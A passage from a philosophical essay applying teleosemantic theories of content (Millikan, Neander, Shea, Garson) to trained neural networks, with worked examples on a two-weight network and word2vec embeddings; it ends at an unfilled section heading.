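No two rows are the same, so these are five different proposals about when the frog makes a mistake. It is hard to find a case that everyone would agree refutes any of them.

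### Living with indeterminacy

Bergman (2021) thinks this lack of agreement may be evidence that the frog's signal has no fully determinate content. That would explain why philosophers still disagree about it, since there would be no fact that any of them had missed. He distinguishes theories that assign implausible contents from theories that fail to assign a unique content, and argues that the second kind of failure is acceptable in the frog's case.

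Bergman compares the frog's case to vagueness, a comparatively limited kind of indeterminacy. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but some men are definitely bald and others definitely aren't. Indeterminacy of this kind seems less damaging to teleosemantics, even though the disjunction problem was about failing to pick out one content.

The same idea applies to the earlier example of 100 signals, with Millikan's and Neander's contents as the only candidates. The 70 signals caused by edible insects are correct on both, so they are definitely correct. The five caused by a looming hand are mistaken on both, so they are definitely mistaken. The 25 caused by drifting debris are correct on one and mistaken on the other, and there is no further fact about whether they are correct. This still allows for misrepresentation, which the crude causal theory does not.

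Bergman also argues that there are good reasons to think this indeterminacy doesn't spread to human beliefs and desires. This matters because it would be hard to accept that nobody's beliefs are determinately about food. One difference is that a person can think "that is small and dark, but it isn't food", whereas a frog has a single signal and can't separate the two properties in thought. Anyone who takes Bergman's view still has to show how human thoughts became more determinate than the perceptual states from which they presumably developed. Writing again in 2024, he described the indeterminacy problems as unusually long-lived and deep, and present throughout teleosemantics.

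In 1995, Daniel Dennett had also found such indeterminacy unproblematic. Scientists who want to count a frog's perceptual errors may find this unsatisfying, because in the example they would have to leave a quarter of the signals unclassified. But they could choose to count either errors of vision or failures to find food, and say which.

### Millikan's later view

Millikan has not accepted that the content is indeterminate, but her later work gives more attention to where representations come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues at length in *Beyond Concepts* (2017) that representations always carry natural information about their contents when the producer makes them in the Normal way. This is close to what Shea had asked for ten years earlier, and it brings her closer to Neander, who holds that sensory states are supposed to carry information about what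 they represent.

They mean different things by information, though. For Neander, a signal carries information about its causes. In a 2021 discussion of neuroscience, Millikan accepted that anything that produces representations of facts needs some way, reliable or not, of detecting those facts, but she denied that it must do so by detecting their effects. The position of the North Star carries information about the direction of the North Pole, even though the pole doesn't cause the star's position, and we can have true, well-supported beliefs about the future. A frog's signal can therefore carry information about food, even though nutritional value has no effect on the frog's eye.

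Millikan also returned to the argument for indeterminacy. Where frogs hunt, a black speck that moves in a certain way is probably a fly, so a frog that catches such specks will probably catch flies. According to the argument, one could therefore explain the frog's success by saying that its signal truly represented a black speck. Millikan replies that this explanation is only statistical, and that we need a causal one. The fact that other black specks nearby were also flies made a meal likely, but the frog was nourished because the speck it swallowed was a fly.

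She adds that people who use this argument tend to confuse malfunction with other kinds of failure. When a frog catches a pellet, its tongue reflex works as it should but fails to get food because of conditions outside the frog. The lack of a malfunction doesn't show that the signal was correct.

This is a good reply if the aim is to explain how the frog gets fed. But Neander wants a causal explanation of how the frog *sees*, and that involves size, darkness and movement. So the demand for a causal explanation favours neither content until we decide what we want to explain.

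Millikan's change of emphasis therefore removes some of the disagreement about producers, but it does not settle the dispute about what counts as a mistake. When a pellet rolls past a healthy frog and sets off the signal, Millikan holds that the signal is false and Neander holds that it is true. When a frog with brain damage produces the same signal in response to a large pale moth, which it catches and digests, Neander counts the signal as a misrepresentation and Millikan does not.

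## Whether training gives the parts of a network functions

Millikan and Neander disagree about which functions give the frog's signal its content, but on both accounts the signal could not have content without such functions. The parts of a frog have functions because of selection among earlier frogs. A neural network has no such ancestry, so its functions would have to come from something else, most obviously the people who designed it or the process that trained it.

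### What the designers intended

An image classifier has the function of labelling images because somebody built it to do that. As with the thermometer, a naturalistic theory of content can't take the designers' intentions for granted, because it has to explain intentions too. A network could still have content derived from those intentions, but the explanation of that content would begin with the designers' minds.

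Engineers' intentions also mostly concern the network's output, since engineers rarely decide what a particular weight or feature should do.

People choose the loss used in training and often supply the correct answers. According to Garson, some selection processes involve minds, as when animals choose their mates, but the resulting traits have their functions because of that history, not because of what anyone now thinks or wants. An engineer's choice of loss is likewise part of the history of a network's weights. Once training starts, the weights change according to the loss and the data, whatever the engineer hopes for.

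### Two weights

A very small network shows what training does. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent of each other and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct output is x₁, so the best possible weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − x₁)².

Gradient descent changes each weight w to w − η ∂L/∂w. Averaging over the four possible pairs of inputs gives slopes of w₁ − 1 and w₂. With a step size η of 0.1, each step therefore makes these changes:

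w₁ → w₁ + 0.1(1 − w₁)

w₂ → w₂ − 0.1w₂

Both weights start at 0.5, and each step closes a tenth of the gap that remains.

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Average loss | Output when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 (correct answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

The first weight, w₁, grew because passing on x₁ made the output more accurate, and the second, w₂, shrank because passing on x₂ made it less accurate. So the effects of w₁ explain why it is now large, which is the kind of explanation that selected-effects functions are supposed to give. This account also allows for malfunction. If a faulty disk changes w₁ to 0.1, it is natural to say that the weight no longer performs its function.

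But selection normally favours some variants over others, and here there is only one network.

### Is this selection?

Long before today's large neural networks existed, Dretske and Papineau both accepted that learning can create functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's conditions for representation with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets.

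Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. Some pattern of its activations may correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern produces the output "panda". Dretske might have resisted this argument. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske thought nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence requires learning and artificial things are not products of learning. Butlin reserves goals for systems whose learning takes account of how their outputs affect later inputs and rewards, as reinforcement learning does, so he doesn't conclude that AlexNet has goals. But he thinks that both reinforcement learning and training like AlexNet's can give functions to a system's features.

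Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that a part can get a function without reproduction, if it lasts longer than others because of what it does. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, discusses Garson's example of an octopus. A neuron that detects crabs has two equally strong connections, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab fights back, and the pain inhibits the connection that led to the attack. The other connection lasts longer because it causes retreat, so on Garson's theory its function is to make the octopus retreat from crabs.

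This seems to closely resemble the case of the two weights, which also started out equal. But Garson's theory needs a limit, because soft rocks on a beach wear away sooner than hard ones, and nobody thinks the hardness of the remaining rocks has a function. Garson's solution was that selection requires a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. His critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, which do affect one another. In 2024, Garson added that this effect must come through the members' use of a common resource, as when animals drink from the same pool.

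Do the two weights pass this test? The average slope for w₁ is w₁ − 1, which doesn't mention w₂, so on average w₁ grows by the same amount whatever w₂ is. Now suppose that the inputs agree more often than not, so that the average of x₁x₂ is some positive number ρ. The slope for w₁ becomes

w₁ − 1 + ρw₂,

and a larger w₂ makes w₁ grow more slowly, because w₂ is already doing part of its work. One could say that the weights now compete to reduce the same error. On Garson's definition, then, whether the weights form a population seems to depend on whether the inputs correlate. It would be strange if w₁ had a function only when they do, since it reduces the error either way. Garson designed the definition for things like neurons, and perhaps it shouldn't decide the matter for weights.

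Roloff rejects Garson's extension and defends Millikan's requirement that things with functions come from reproduction or copying. He argues that without reproduction, selection can only make a population smaller, so it can explain why one individual survived but not why a trait spread. He prefers to say that the octopus's connection has a derived function. Natural selection probably gave brains a mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to successful behaviour, and the strengthened connections get their functions from that mechanism, just as a chameleon's new pattern gets its function from the mechanism that produces it.

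One can extend this account to networks because Millikan's definition requires copying but not genes, and programmers have copied gradient descent from one project to the next because it lowers the loss. The training program would then have a direct function and w₁ a derived one, without any need for a population of weights. Awkwardly, the weights of the first network trained this way would have had no such function, even though the training worked in the same way.

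*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds the missing variation in the random starting weights of large networks, on which gradient descent acts as a "selective force" by strengthening the useful patterns and weakening the rest. Arthur's definition of cumulative selection, in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), doesn't require a population. A single system qualifies if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and the current state tends to last about as long as recent ones did. Arthur gives the example of a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spun all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on a given phrase, but only about ten minutes if each correct letter stayed in place.

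Arthur counts neural networks among his examples. The two weights do change less as they improve. For example, w₁ changes by 0.05 in the first step and by 0.02 in the tenth. But random variation is harder to find, because gradient descent calculates the direction of each change instead of trying changes at random.

A comparison suggests that this difference matters less than it seems. Imagine a large population of networks whose values of w₁ follow a bell curve with variance σ², and let each network leave copies in proportion to e^(−sL), where L is its average loss and s sets the strength of selection. If selection is weak, the average value of w₁ changes in one generation by about

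−sσ² ∂L/∂w₁,

which is a step of gradient descent with η = sσ². If sσ² is 0.1 and the average starts at 0.5, it moves to about 0.545, while gradient descent moves to 0.55. Gradient descent therefore gets to nearly the same place without producing any of the networks that would have failed.

Theories differ on whether functions require real failures. Millikan's definition of a direct function, which Roloff quotes, refers to a set of items that includes some without the favoured characteristic, so a hypothetical comparison isn't enough. Shea's account, varitel semantics, doesn't require this. On his account, learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome just as natural selection can. Butlin explains why Shea lists particular processes instead of assigning a function to anything that persists because of its effects. In a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists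 because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably achieve an outcome in varied conditions.

Shea's answer seems best for networks. A theory of content requires a history in which a part's effects explain why the part is there, and the part must be able to fail. Training meets both requirements, whether or not we call it selection. But Shea's answer depends on a list of approved processes, and someone who doubts that training belongs with natural selection will want a better reason than that the two produce similar results.

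### By-products and copies

Training doesn't give every part of a network a function. After ten steps, w₂ is still about 0.17, and it makes the output worse whenever the inputs differ. It has that value because training stopped early, not because the value helped. Or suppose the network has a third input, x₃, which is always 0 during training. The slope for its weight, w₃, is the error times 0, so w₃ keeps its starting value. If x₃ is 1 when people later use the network, w₃ will affect the output, but training never favoured that effect.

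By-products are harder to recognise in a large network. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. Both heat up when connected to electricity, but the model misses that the bulb's parts are there to produce light. She is criticising a method in neuroscience that compares trained networks with brains. Yamins and colleagues (2014), for example, trained a network only to classify objects, and found that its highest layer predicted about 48.5 per cent of the variance in the firing of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. Elber-Dorozko warns that such matches are poor evidence about how brains do things they were not adapted to do, such as playing chess.

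A probe might be able to read the brightness of a picture off an image classifier's activations, but this doesn't show that training favoured those activations for carrying information about brightness. They may carry it only as a by-product, as a bulb gives off heat.

Unlike biologists, who cannot rerun the evolution of the frog, researchers can train the network again on pictures of equal brightness to see whether the same activations develop. They can also save the weights at every stage of training.

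Developers usually train a network once and then make many copies of its weights. These copies are reproductions in Millikan's sense, because if a weight in the original had been different, the copy's weight would have differed in the same way. A copy can therefore inherit the original's functions without being trained itself, much as a newborn frog's heart has the function of pumping blood. People also keep and copy the networks that perform well and delete others, so there is a real population under selection. But the members of this population are whole networks, so the useless w₃ spreads as fast as w₁, just as the balls at the bottom of Sober's toy are red although the toy doesn't select for redness.

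### Swampman

The best-known objection to theories that base content on history comes from Donald Davidson. In his 1987 story, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and happens to assemble an exact replica of him from other matter. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped his brain, so his states have no selected-effects functions. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he doesn't believe or want anything, which many people find absurd.

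Neander said that a defender of teleosemantics can either try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts, or grant the intuition and deny that it refutes the theory. She, Millikan and Papineau all replied that teleosemantics is about real creatures, and that Swampman is imaginary. Papineau compared the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O, which nobody can refute by imagining another liquid that looks and behaves like water. Millikan also argued that people resemble one another because they share a history, whereas Swampman resembles them only by accident, so what we know about people gives us no grounds for conclusions about him.

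Papineau accepts that real Swampmen would threaten the theory if there were enough of them, though he thinks a few could be set aside for the sake of a simpler theory.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the objection that language models did not evolve. They favour Shea's response, on which Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. They conclude that the lack of an evolutionary history need not prevent a language model from representing things. This seems right, but a trained language model is not much like Swampman, because it has been trained extensively and he has neither evolved nor learned anything. The comparison holds only if natural selection is the sole source of functions, which most teleosemanticists deny.

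A network whose weights came out right by chance would be a closer match to Swampman. This won't happen to a network with billions of weights, but it can easily happen to one with two. If a program picks each weight at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then on average one network in 121 will start with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. That network makes no errors, and nothing in its past explains why. Anyone with a computer can quickly produce such a case, but these cases hardly threaten Papineau's view, because few people have a strong intuition that such a network represents anything.

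Suppose the owner of the lucky network trains it for a hundred steps. Both slopes are zero, so the weights don't change. But they have survived a process that would have altered them if the outputs had been wrong. On Shea's account, they have arguably gained functions, although the network does exactly what it did before. Critics will say that a difference in content should make a difference to what a system does. Teleosemanticists can answer that many useful classifications depend on history. Garson's examples include igneous rocks and siblings.

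It is also hard to say when an ordinary network acquires its functions. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what determines content within an already organised system, and was not meant to explain how such organisation arises. There may be no first training step at which w₁ has a function. Butlin takes this view of agency and says that systems become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do. He adds that they remain agents after learning stops, because their outputs still result from it.

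### Theories that do without a selection history

Some philosophers avoid the Swampman problem by dropping the requirement that a trait have a history in order to have a function. In "Teleosemantics without Etiology" (2014), Bence Nanay relies on a theory that bases a trait's function on how it *would* contribute to fitness in circumstances similar to the actual ones. On this theory, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as he exists. To apply the idea to the lucky network, one could replace fitness with low loss and note that a smaller w₁ would make the loss higher. But a network in ordinary use has no loss, because the loss is part of the training program. Someone has to choose a standard for the network, so the function again depends on the designer's intentions.

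Gualtiero Piccinini's account has a similar difficulty. He bases functions on the regular contributions that parts make to the goals of organisms, such as survival. A network's parts can contribute to its users' goals, but these are goals that people have in mind, and a theory of content can't presuppose them.

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that the content of a representation depends on the system's future learning. The content is what that learning reliably tends to put the representation in better informational contact with, as the system corrects its errors. Buckner thinks his theory explains better than Dretske's how learners can make mistakes while their states still have determinate contents.

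Before training, the output of the two-weight network correlates equally well with x₁ and x₂, at about 0.71. After ten steps, the correlation is 0.98 with x₁ and 0.21 with x₂. Buckner's idea suggests that the output was about x₁ from the start, because error correction was leading toward x₁. His own theory, however, concerns whole agents that detect their own mistakes, which this network can't do. But training usually ends, and a network with fixed weights no longer corrects its errors, so it isn't clear what future would give its states their contents. One could appeal to what further training would do, but that depends on the choice of data and loss.

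The AI alignment theorist Abram Demski has suggested that meaning arises where something is optimised for accuracy. Roughly, a map is about a territory because some process adjusts the map to fit the territory. This account works well for the output of the small network, which training adjusts to fit x₁. It is less clear whether it works for activations in the middle of a large network. Training adjusts them to improve the final output, which they may do without fitting anything in particular.

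### Burge's objection

Swampman is supposed to be a case where something has content but teleosemantics implies that it has none. Tyler Burge raises the opposite objection in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), that such theories imply there are representations in far too many places. Many simple organisms have states whose function is to respond to something around them, and Burge thinks biologists can explain these states completely without calling them accurate or inaccurate. He also argues that biological functions concern practical success, which is different from accuracy. For Burge, perception begins with constancies, like those in Schulte's repair of Neander's theory.

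The two-weight network illustrates his worry. If training gives its output the function of matching x₁, then the output is mistaken whenever the inputs differ, since after ten steps its size is 0.65 instead of 1. Yet the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ already fully describes what the network does, and it is hard to see what we learn by adding that the network *misrepresents* x₁.

A teleosemanticist can reply that functions are necessary but not sufficient for representation, and add a further condition, such as Shea's robustness or Schulte's constancy mechanisms. An image classifier that responds the same way to a panda near or far, in sun or in shade, might meet such a condition, and the two-weight network would not. But these conditions concern how a system works now. A teleosemanticist who adds them accepts part of Burge's point, because the right history is then no longer enough to make a state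 a representation.

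## A consumer-based analysis of word embeddings

If training gives functions to some parts of a network, Millikan's procedure should assign contents to those parts. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has tried this on word2vec, a small language network that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2013. A Umeå University notice for Mallory's March 2023 talk describes word2vec as the place to start. Word2vec is not fine-tuned and has no attention heads, the components that later language models use to combine information from different words.

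Word2vec gives each word a list of numbers, or vector, called a *word embedding*. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors. The idea that such words also have similar meanings is called the *distributional hypothesis*, and linguists had it long before neural networks could handle language well. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with invented counts. "Dog" occurs near "paws" 50 times and "cat" 48 times, but "bird" never does. "Dog" occurs near "bark" 77 times and "cat" only 4. Each word's row of counts is already a crude embedding. Word2vec produces much shorter ones, often of a few hundred numbers, by training a network to predict which words occur together.

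### The skip-gram objective

Word2vec comes in two versions. The one that matters here, *skip-gram*, predicts the neighbours of a given word. The training program goes through a large body of text and pairs each word with the words a few places to either side of it. Every word in the vocabulary has two vectors. The program uses its *word vector*, v, when the word is the one whose neighbours are to be predicted, and its *context vector*, u, when the word is a possible neighbour. In the basic version, the probability of finding the neighbour c near the word w is

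p(c | w) = exp(v(w) · u(c)) / Σ exp(v(w) · u(c′)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and the sum runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. With 100,000 words or more, that sum is too expensive to compute at each step.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier task called *negative sampling*. For each real pair from the text, the program makes k fake pairs by keeping the word and drawing neighbours at random. The network then has to tell real pairs from fake ones. It gives a pair the probability σ(v(w) · u(c)) of being real, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and training adjusts both sets of vectors to raise

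log σ(v(w) · u(c)) + Σ log σ(−v(w) · u(n)),

where the sum now runs over only the k random neighbours n. The first term rewards a high product for the real pair, and the second rewards low products for the fakes. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 fakes for each real pair worked well with small bodies of text, and that 2 to 5 could be enough with large ones.

### Where training leads

An invented case shows which products are best. Suppose the text yields 10,000 pairs. "Cat" is the word in 100 of them, "purr" is the neighbour in 50, and 10 pairs contain both. If the two had nothing to do with each other, one would expect 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 such pairs, so they occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict. The logarithm of this ratio is their *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

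PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))].

Here it is ln 20, or about 3.0.

If k is 5, the 100 real "cat" pairs come with 500 fake ones. Since "purr" makes up 0.5 per cent of all neighbours, we expect 2.5 of the fake pairs to be "cat"–"purr", alongside the 10 real ones. The best estimate of the probability that a "cat"–"purr" pair is real is therefore 10/12.5 = 0.8. The product of the vectors must be ln 4, or about 1.39, for σ to give 0.8, and ln 4 equals ln 20 − ln 5.

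Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), proved that this holds for every pair. At the optimum,

v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k.

They derived this result by isolating the part of the objective that concerns a single pair and setting its slope to zero. Nobody had designed the network to compute PMI, which linguists had used for years to measure how strongly words are associated.

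The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for each product to take its best value independently of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) says this requires at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts, and mentions later work that relaxes the assumption. Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained some on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 5, the objective missed its best possible value by 39.3 per cent with 100 dimensions and by 7.1 per cent with 1,000. Some error is unavoidable with any number of dimensions, because a pair that never occurs has a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity, which cannot be the product of two finite vectors.

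### The content of an embedding

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) argues that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, as a hen's call does. He holds that their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear.

Millikan's procedure leads to the same conclusion. The obvious consumer during training is the step that multiplies a word vector by a context vector and turns the result into a probability. Its function is to separate real pairs from fake ones, since the vectors have their current values because those values separated the pairs. To explain its success with "cat" and "purr", we have to mention that these words occur together much more often than chance would predict, but we don't have to mention cats. The words occur together because cats purr and people write about it,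 but that belongs to a more detailed explanation, just as the source of the heart's electrical impulses does. If cats had never purred and people had written the same sentences anyway, this step would have worked equally well.

The directive content is presumably something like "give 'purr' a probability of 0.8". Attributing directive content is open to Artiga's complaint that, on Millikan's core theory, *every* representation directs its consumer to do something. But if any representation has directive content, an embedding in training is a good candidate. Like the hen's chicks, the scoring step has one fixed response to each signal, and it doesn't combine the embedding with a separate goal.

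It is less clear *which* text the content concerns. A bee dance is about nectar now because its time and place are part of the signal, whereas an embedding doesn't include a date. All the successes that shaped the embedding involved pairs from the training text, which suggests that the content is about that text only. The embedding would then be mistaken only where training fell short, for example because of too few dimensions. Alternatively, the training text could be seen as a sample, and the content as being about how people use the word in general. An embedding of "corona" from 2013 would then have become badly wrong in 2020 without any change in its numbers. The first reading seems closer to Millikan's procedure, but it makes embeddings rather uninteresting as representations, since people rarely use them to learn about the particular news articles in the training text.

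### Embeddings and their features

Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. An example suggests why this distinction might be needed. Suppose "cat" has the word vector (1, 0.39) and "purr" has the context vector (1, 1), which gives the required dot product of 1.39. If we double every word vector and halve every context vector, "cat" becomes (2, 0.78) and "purr" becomes (0.5, 0.5), but their dot product is still 1.39. Rotating all the vectors together also changes the numbers in them but keeps every dot product the same. Neither change affects the model's predictions.

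So the numbers in the vector for "cat" have no meaning apart from the context vectors that the scoring step multiplies them by, just as the length of a waggle run has no meaning apart from how far the watching bees fly. This supports a consumer-based account. It also explains why it is a mistake to ask what the first number in an embedding represents, since rotating all the word and context vectors together can change that number without changing any score.

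The rotation preserves a feature in the sense of a *direction*, because the direction rotates along with the vectors. Suppose that moving a word vector in some direction raises its dot products with the vectors for "paws", "fur" and "vet". That direction, which many embeddings can share, might then have a content about a class of contexts, whereas the embedding of "cat" has a content about the word "cat". But a direction that a researcher picks out could be a by-product that did not improve the predictions, so attributing content to it requires a separate explanation of why training favoured it.

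### Vector arithmetic

In a well-known word2vec example, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result closer to "Paris" than to any other word vector. Mallory uses results like this to argue that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for *iconic* representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. Bee dances also meet these conditions.

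Levy and Goldberg's result makes it possible to write down the mapping, at least for ideal vectors. Subtracting one word vector from another removes log k, and for any context c,

(v(Madrid) − v(Spain)) · u(c) = log [P(c | Madrid) / P(c | Spain)].

The difference between the vectors for "Madrid" and "Spain" therefore represents the ratio of each context word's frequency around "Madrid" to its frequency around "Spain". Suppose "mayor" makes up 2 per cent of the context words around "Madrid" and 0.5 per cent of those around "Spain", so it is four times as common around "Madrid". If it makes up 0.6 per cent of those around "France", then adding the difference to the vector for "France" gives a vector that fits a word with "mayor" as 2.4 per cent of its context words. Adding a fixed vector to an embedding thus corresponds to multiplying the frequency of each context word by its own fixed factor.

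Sums of two word vectors have a similar explanation. Mikolov and colleagues point out that adding word vectors amounts to multiplying their context distributions. This works roughly like "and", since only contexts that are likely for both words stay likely. The four nearest neighbours of "Czech" plus "currency" included "koruna", but also "Polish zolty". Those of "Russian" plus "river" included "Volga River", but also "Moscow".

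Actual embeddings only approximate this. Skip-gram vectors with 300 dimensions solved about 60 per cent of a standard set of word analogies, even with the words in the question excluded as answers.

Shea objected that some such correspondence always exists, however odd. For word embeddings, the correspondence follows a simple rule, and the scoring step treats every vector in the same way, so even a vector that belongs to no word corresponds to a definite pattern of contexts. In this respect the embeddings are like Shea's orderly code for bees rather than his jumbled one. But his other doubt still applies, because the scoring step takes one word vector at a time and never adds or subtracts vectors. People exploit the arithmetic afterwards, but for Shea only exploitation by the system itself counts.

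### After training

Levy and Goldberg mention that people usually keep the word vectors after training and ignore the context vectors. This makes it awkward to identify the consumer, because the scoring step needs both sets of vectors, but other programs later use the word vectors alone to sort documents or compare words.

The embeddings can keep their contents after a consumer is gone, because their history of selection remains. But new consumers may give them additional contents. For example, a program that ranks pairs of words by how similar their vectors are succeeds when the pairs it ranks highest are those that human raters judge most similar in meaning. If people keep the vectors because of that success, Millikan's procedure seems to yield a content about meaning as well as one about contexts.

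These contents differ in practice. Levy and Goldberg compared trained vectors with a table of numbers calculated directly from the counts, with negative values set to zero. With k = 5, the table came within 0.00004 per cent of the best value of the training objective, far closer than the trained vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Yet on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the trained vectors scored 61.9 per cent and the table 46.6. On a mixed set of analogies, the table did slightly better. So the most accurate record of contexts isn't always the most useful to a later consumer.

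The engineers cared about these later uses from the start. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that they were free to simplify the training task as long as the vectors stayed good, and they chose how to draw the fake neighbours by comparing results on several tasks. If the designers' intentions fixed an embedding's function, that function would be to capture relations among words, and telling real pairs from fake ones would only be a means to it. Mallory's talk in Umeå also discussed whether designers' intentions fix the functions of artefacts. A teleosemanticist can answer that the engineers chose among whole sets of vectors, while gradient descent explains why the vector for "cat" contains the numbers it does. That seems a good reason to start with contexts, though it doesn't rule out a second content that depends on the engineers' choices.

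Grindrod and colleagues distinguish two ways the contexts of a word like "cat" might be related to its meaning. The word's relations to other words might determine its meaning, or its meaning might determine how people use it and so which words it occurs with. In the first case, an embedding that represents the word's contexts comes close to representing its meaning. In the second, the embedding represents an effect of the meaning, and a theorist has to reconstruct the meaning from that effect. Teleosemantics can't decide between these possibilities, because they are claims about English and not about the network.

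### Neander's rule

Neander designed her theory for perception, so applying it to word2vec extends it. On her theory, a representation's content depends on what its producer was selected to respond to. The producer of the stored vector for "cat" is the training program, which changed the vector in response to pairs of words in the text. The content is therefore how often "cat" occurs with various neighbours, much as on the consumer-based account. Her second clause doesn't make the content about cats, because responses to text lowered the loss whether or not they were a means of responding to cats.

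The two accounts agree here because the same pairs from the text both changed the vector and determined whether the predictions were right. For the frog, these roles are split between the look of the prey and its food value, and either can be present without the other.

However, the agreement depends on taking the stored vector as the vehicle. As Grindrod and colleagues describe the network, each word has its own input neuron, and its vector consists of the weights from this neuron to the middle layer. When "cat" is the input, the middle layer's activations are the same numbers as those weights. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle, and the difference between stored weights and activations matters even in a network this small. The producer of the activations is the first layer, which responds to the word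 "cat" in the input, so Neander's rule gives them the content "the word 'cat' is here". The scoring step needs them to have a different content, that the neighbouring words are of the sort that usually surround "cat".

If we take the activations to be about the current sentence, Neander's and Millikan's rules again give different results. Suppose "cat" occurs in a medical article about CAT scans, with none of its usual neighbours. The activations for "cat" are correct on Neander's rule and mistaken on Millikan's. Now suppose a fault produces the activations for "dog" when the input is "cat", but the neighbours happen to be "barked" and "kennel". These activations are mistaken on Neander's rule and correct on Millikan's, like the signal of the brain-damaged frog that catches a moth. On both rules the activations are about text, but on Neander's they are about the word the network received,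 and on Millikan's they are about the words around it.

The problem arises partly because word2vec uses the same vector for "cat" in every sentence. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, still have one static embedding for each word. But they turn it into a "contextualised" embedding that depends on the surrounding text. The producer of the contextualised embedding responds to the neighbouring words, so it can produce a different one for "cat" in the article about scans, which leaves less room for the two accounts to differ.

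## Producers and consumers inside trained networks

In word2vec, it is easy to see what produces a vector and what uses it. Larger networks pass activations through dozens of layers, and no engineer decided what those activations should be. Researchers look for representations in these networks mainly with probes and interventions. These experiments can show what a state responds to and what it affects. But on Millikan's and Neander's theories, what a state represents also depends on what training selected, which is harder to observe.

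### Information, use and selection

A successful probe shows that activations carry information about a property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this as mutual information,

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone looks at the activation R, and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that it is less obvious what else follows from a probe's success. One problem is that the probe might do work that the network itself cannot do. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where clues that baffle one person may be easy for someone cleverer. Researchers therefore prefer small, usually linear probes, because if a simple probe can do the work, the network presumably can too. A probe's failure is weaker evidence, since the network may succeed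 where a simple probe fails.

Interventions test whether later layers use the information. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because networks often contain several parts that can each produce the same output. Removing one may make no difference even if it was contributing to that output.

Neither a probe nor an intervention shows what training favoured. In the two-weight network after ten steps, w₂ is still about 0.17 only because training stopped early. A probe could read x₂ perfectly from the product w₂x₂, and an intervention that flipped the product's sign would change the output by about 0.35. But setting the product to zero would halve the average loss, from about 0.030 to 0.015. The product therefore carries information about x₂ and affects the output, but it has no selected-effects function of doing either.

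A better test of selection is to remove the information and see whether the loss rises on data like the training data. This test still examines only the network as it is now, but it distinguishes parts that help from parts that merely have effects.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways scientists talk about representations. Some count any state that carries information as a representation. Others require that the information be useful for some task and in a format the system could use. Still others require that the system actually use the information.

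These ways of talking treat errors differently. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so information alone gives no reason to call those states misrepresentations. When a brain area responds to electrical sockets as it does to faces, researchers can call this a mistake if they assume that the area's task is to find faces. Once they know how the response affects behaviour, they can also ask whether it led the person to act as if a face were there.

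Baker and colleagues don't think any of these concepts is the correct one, because each suits different research. They also warn that showing that a state is used doesn't settle its content, citing the dispute about the frog as an example.

### Harding's criteria

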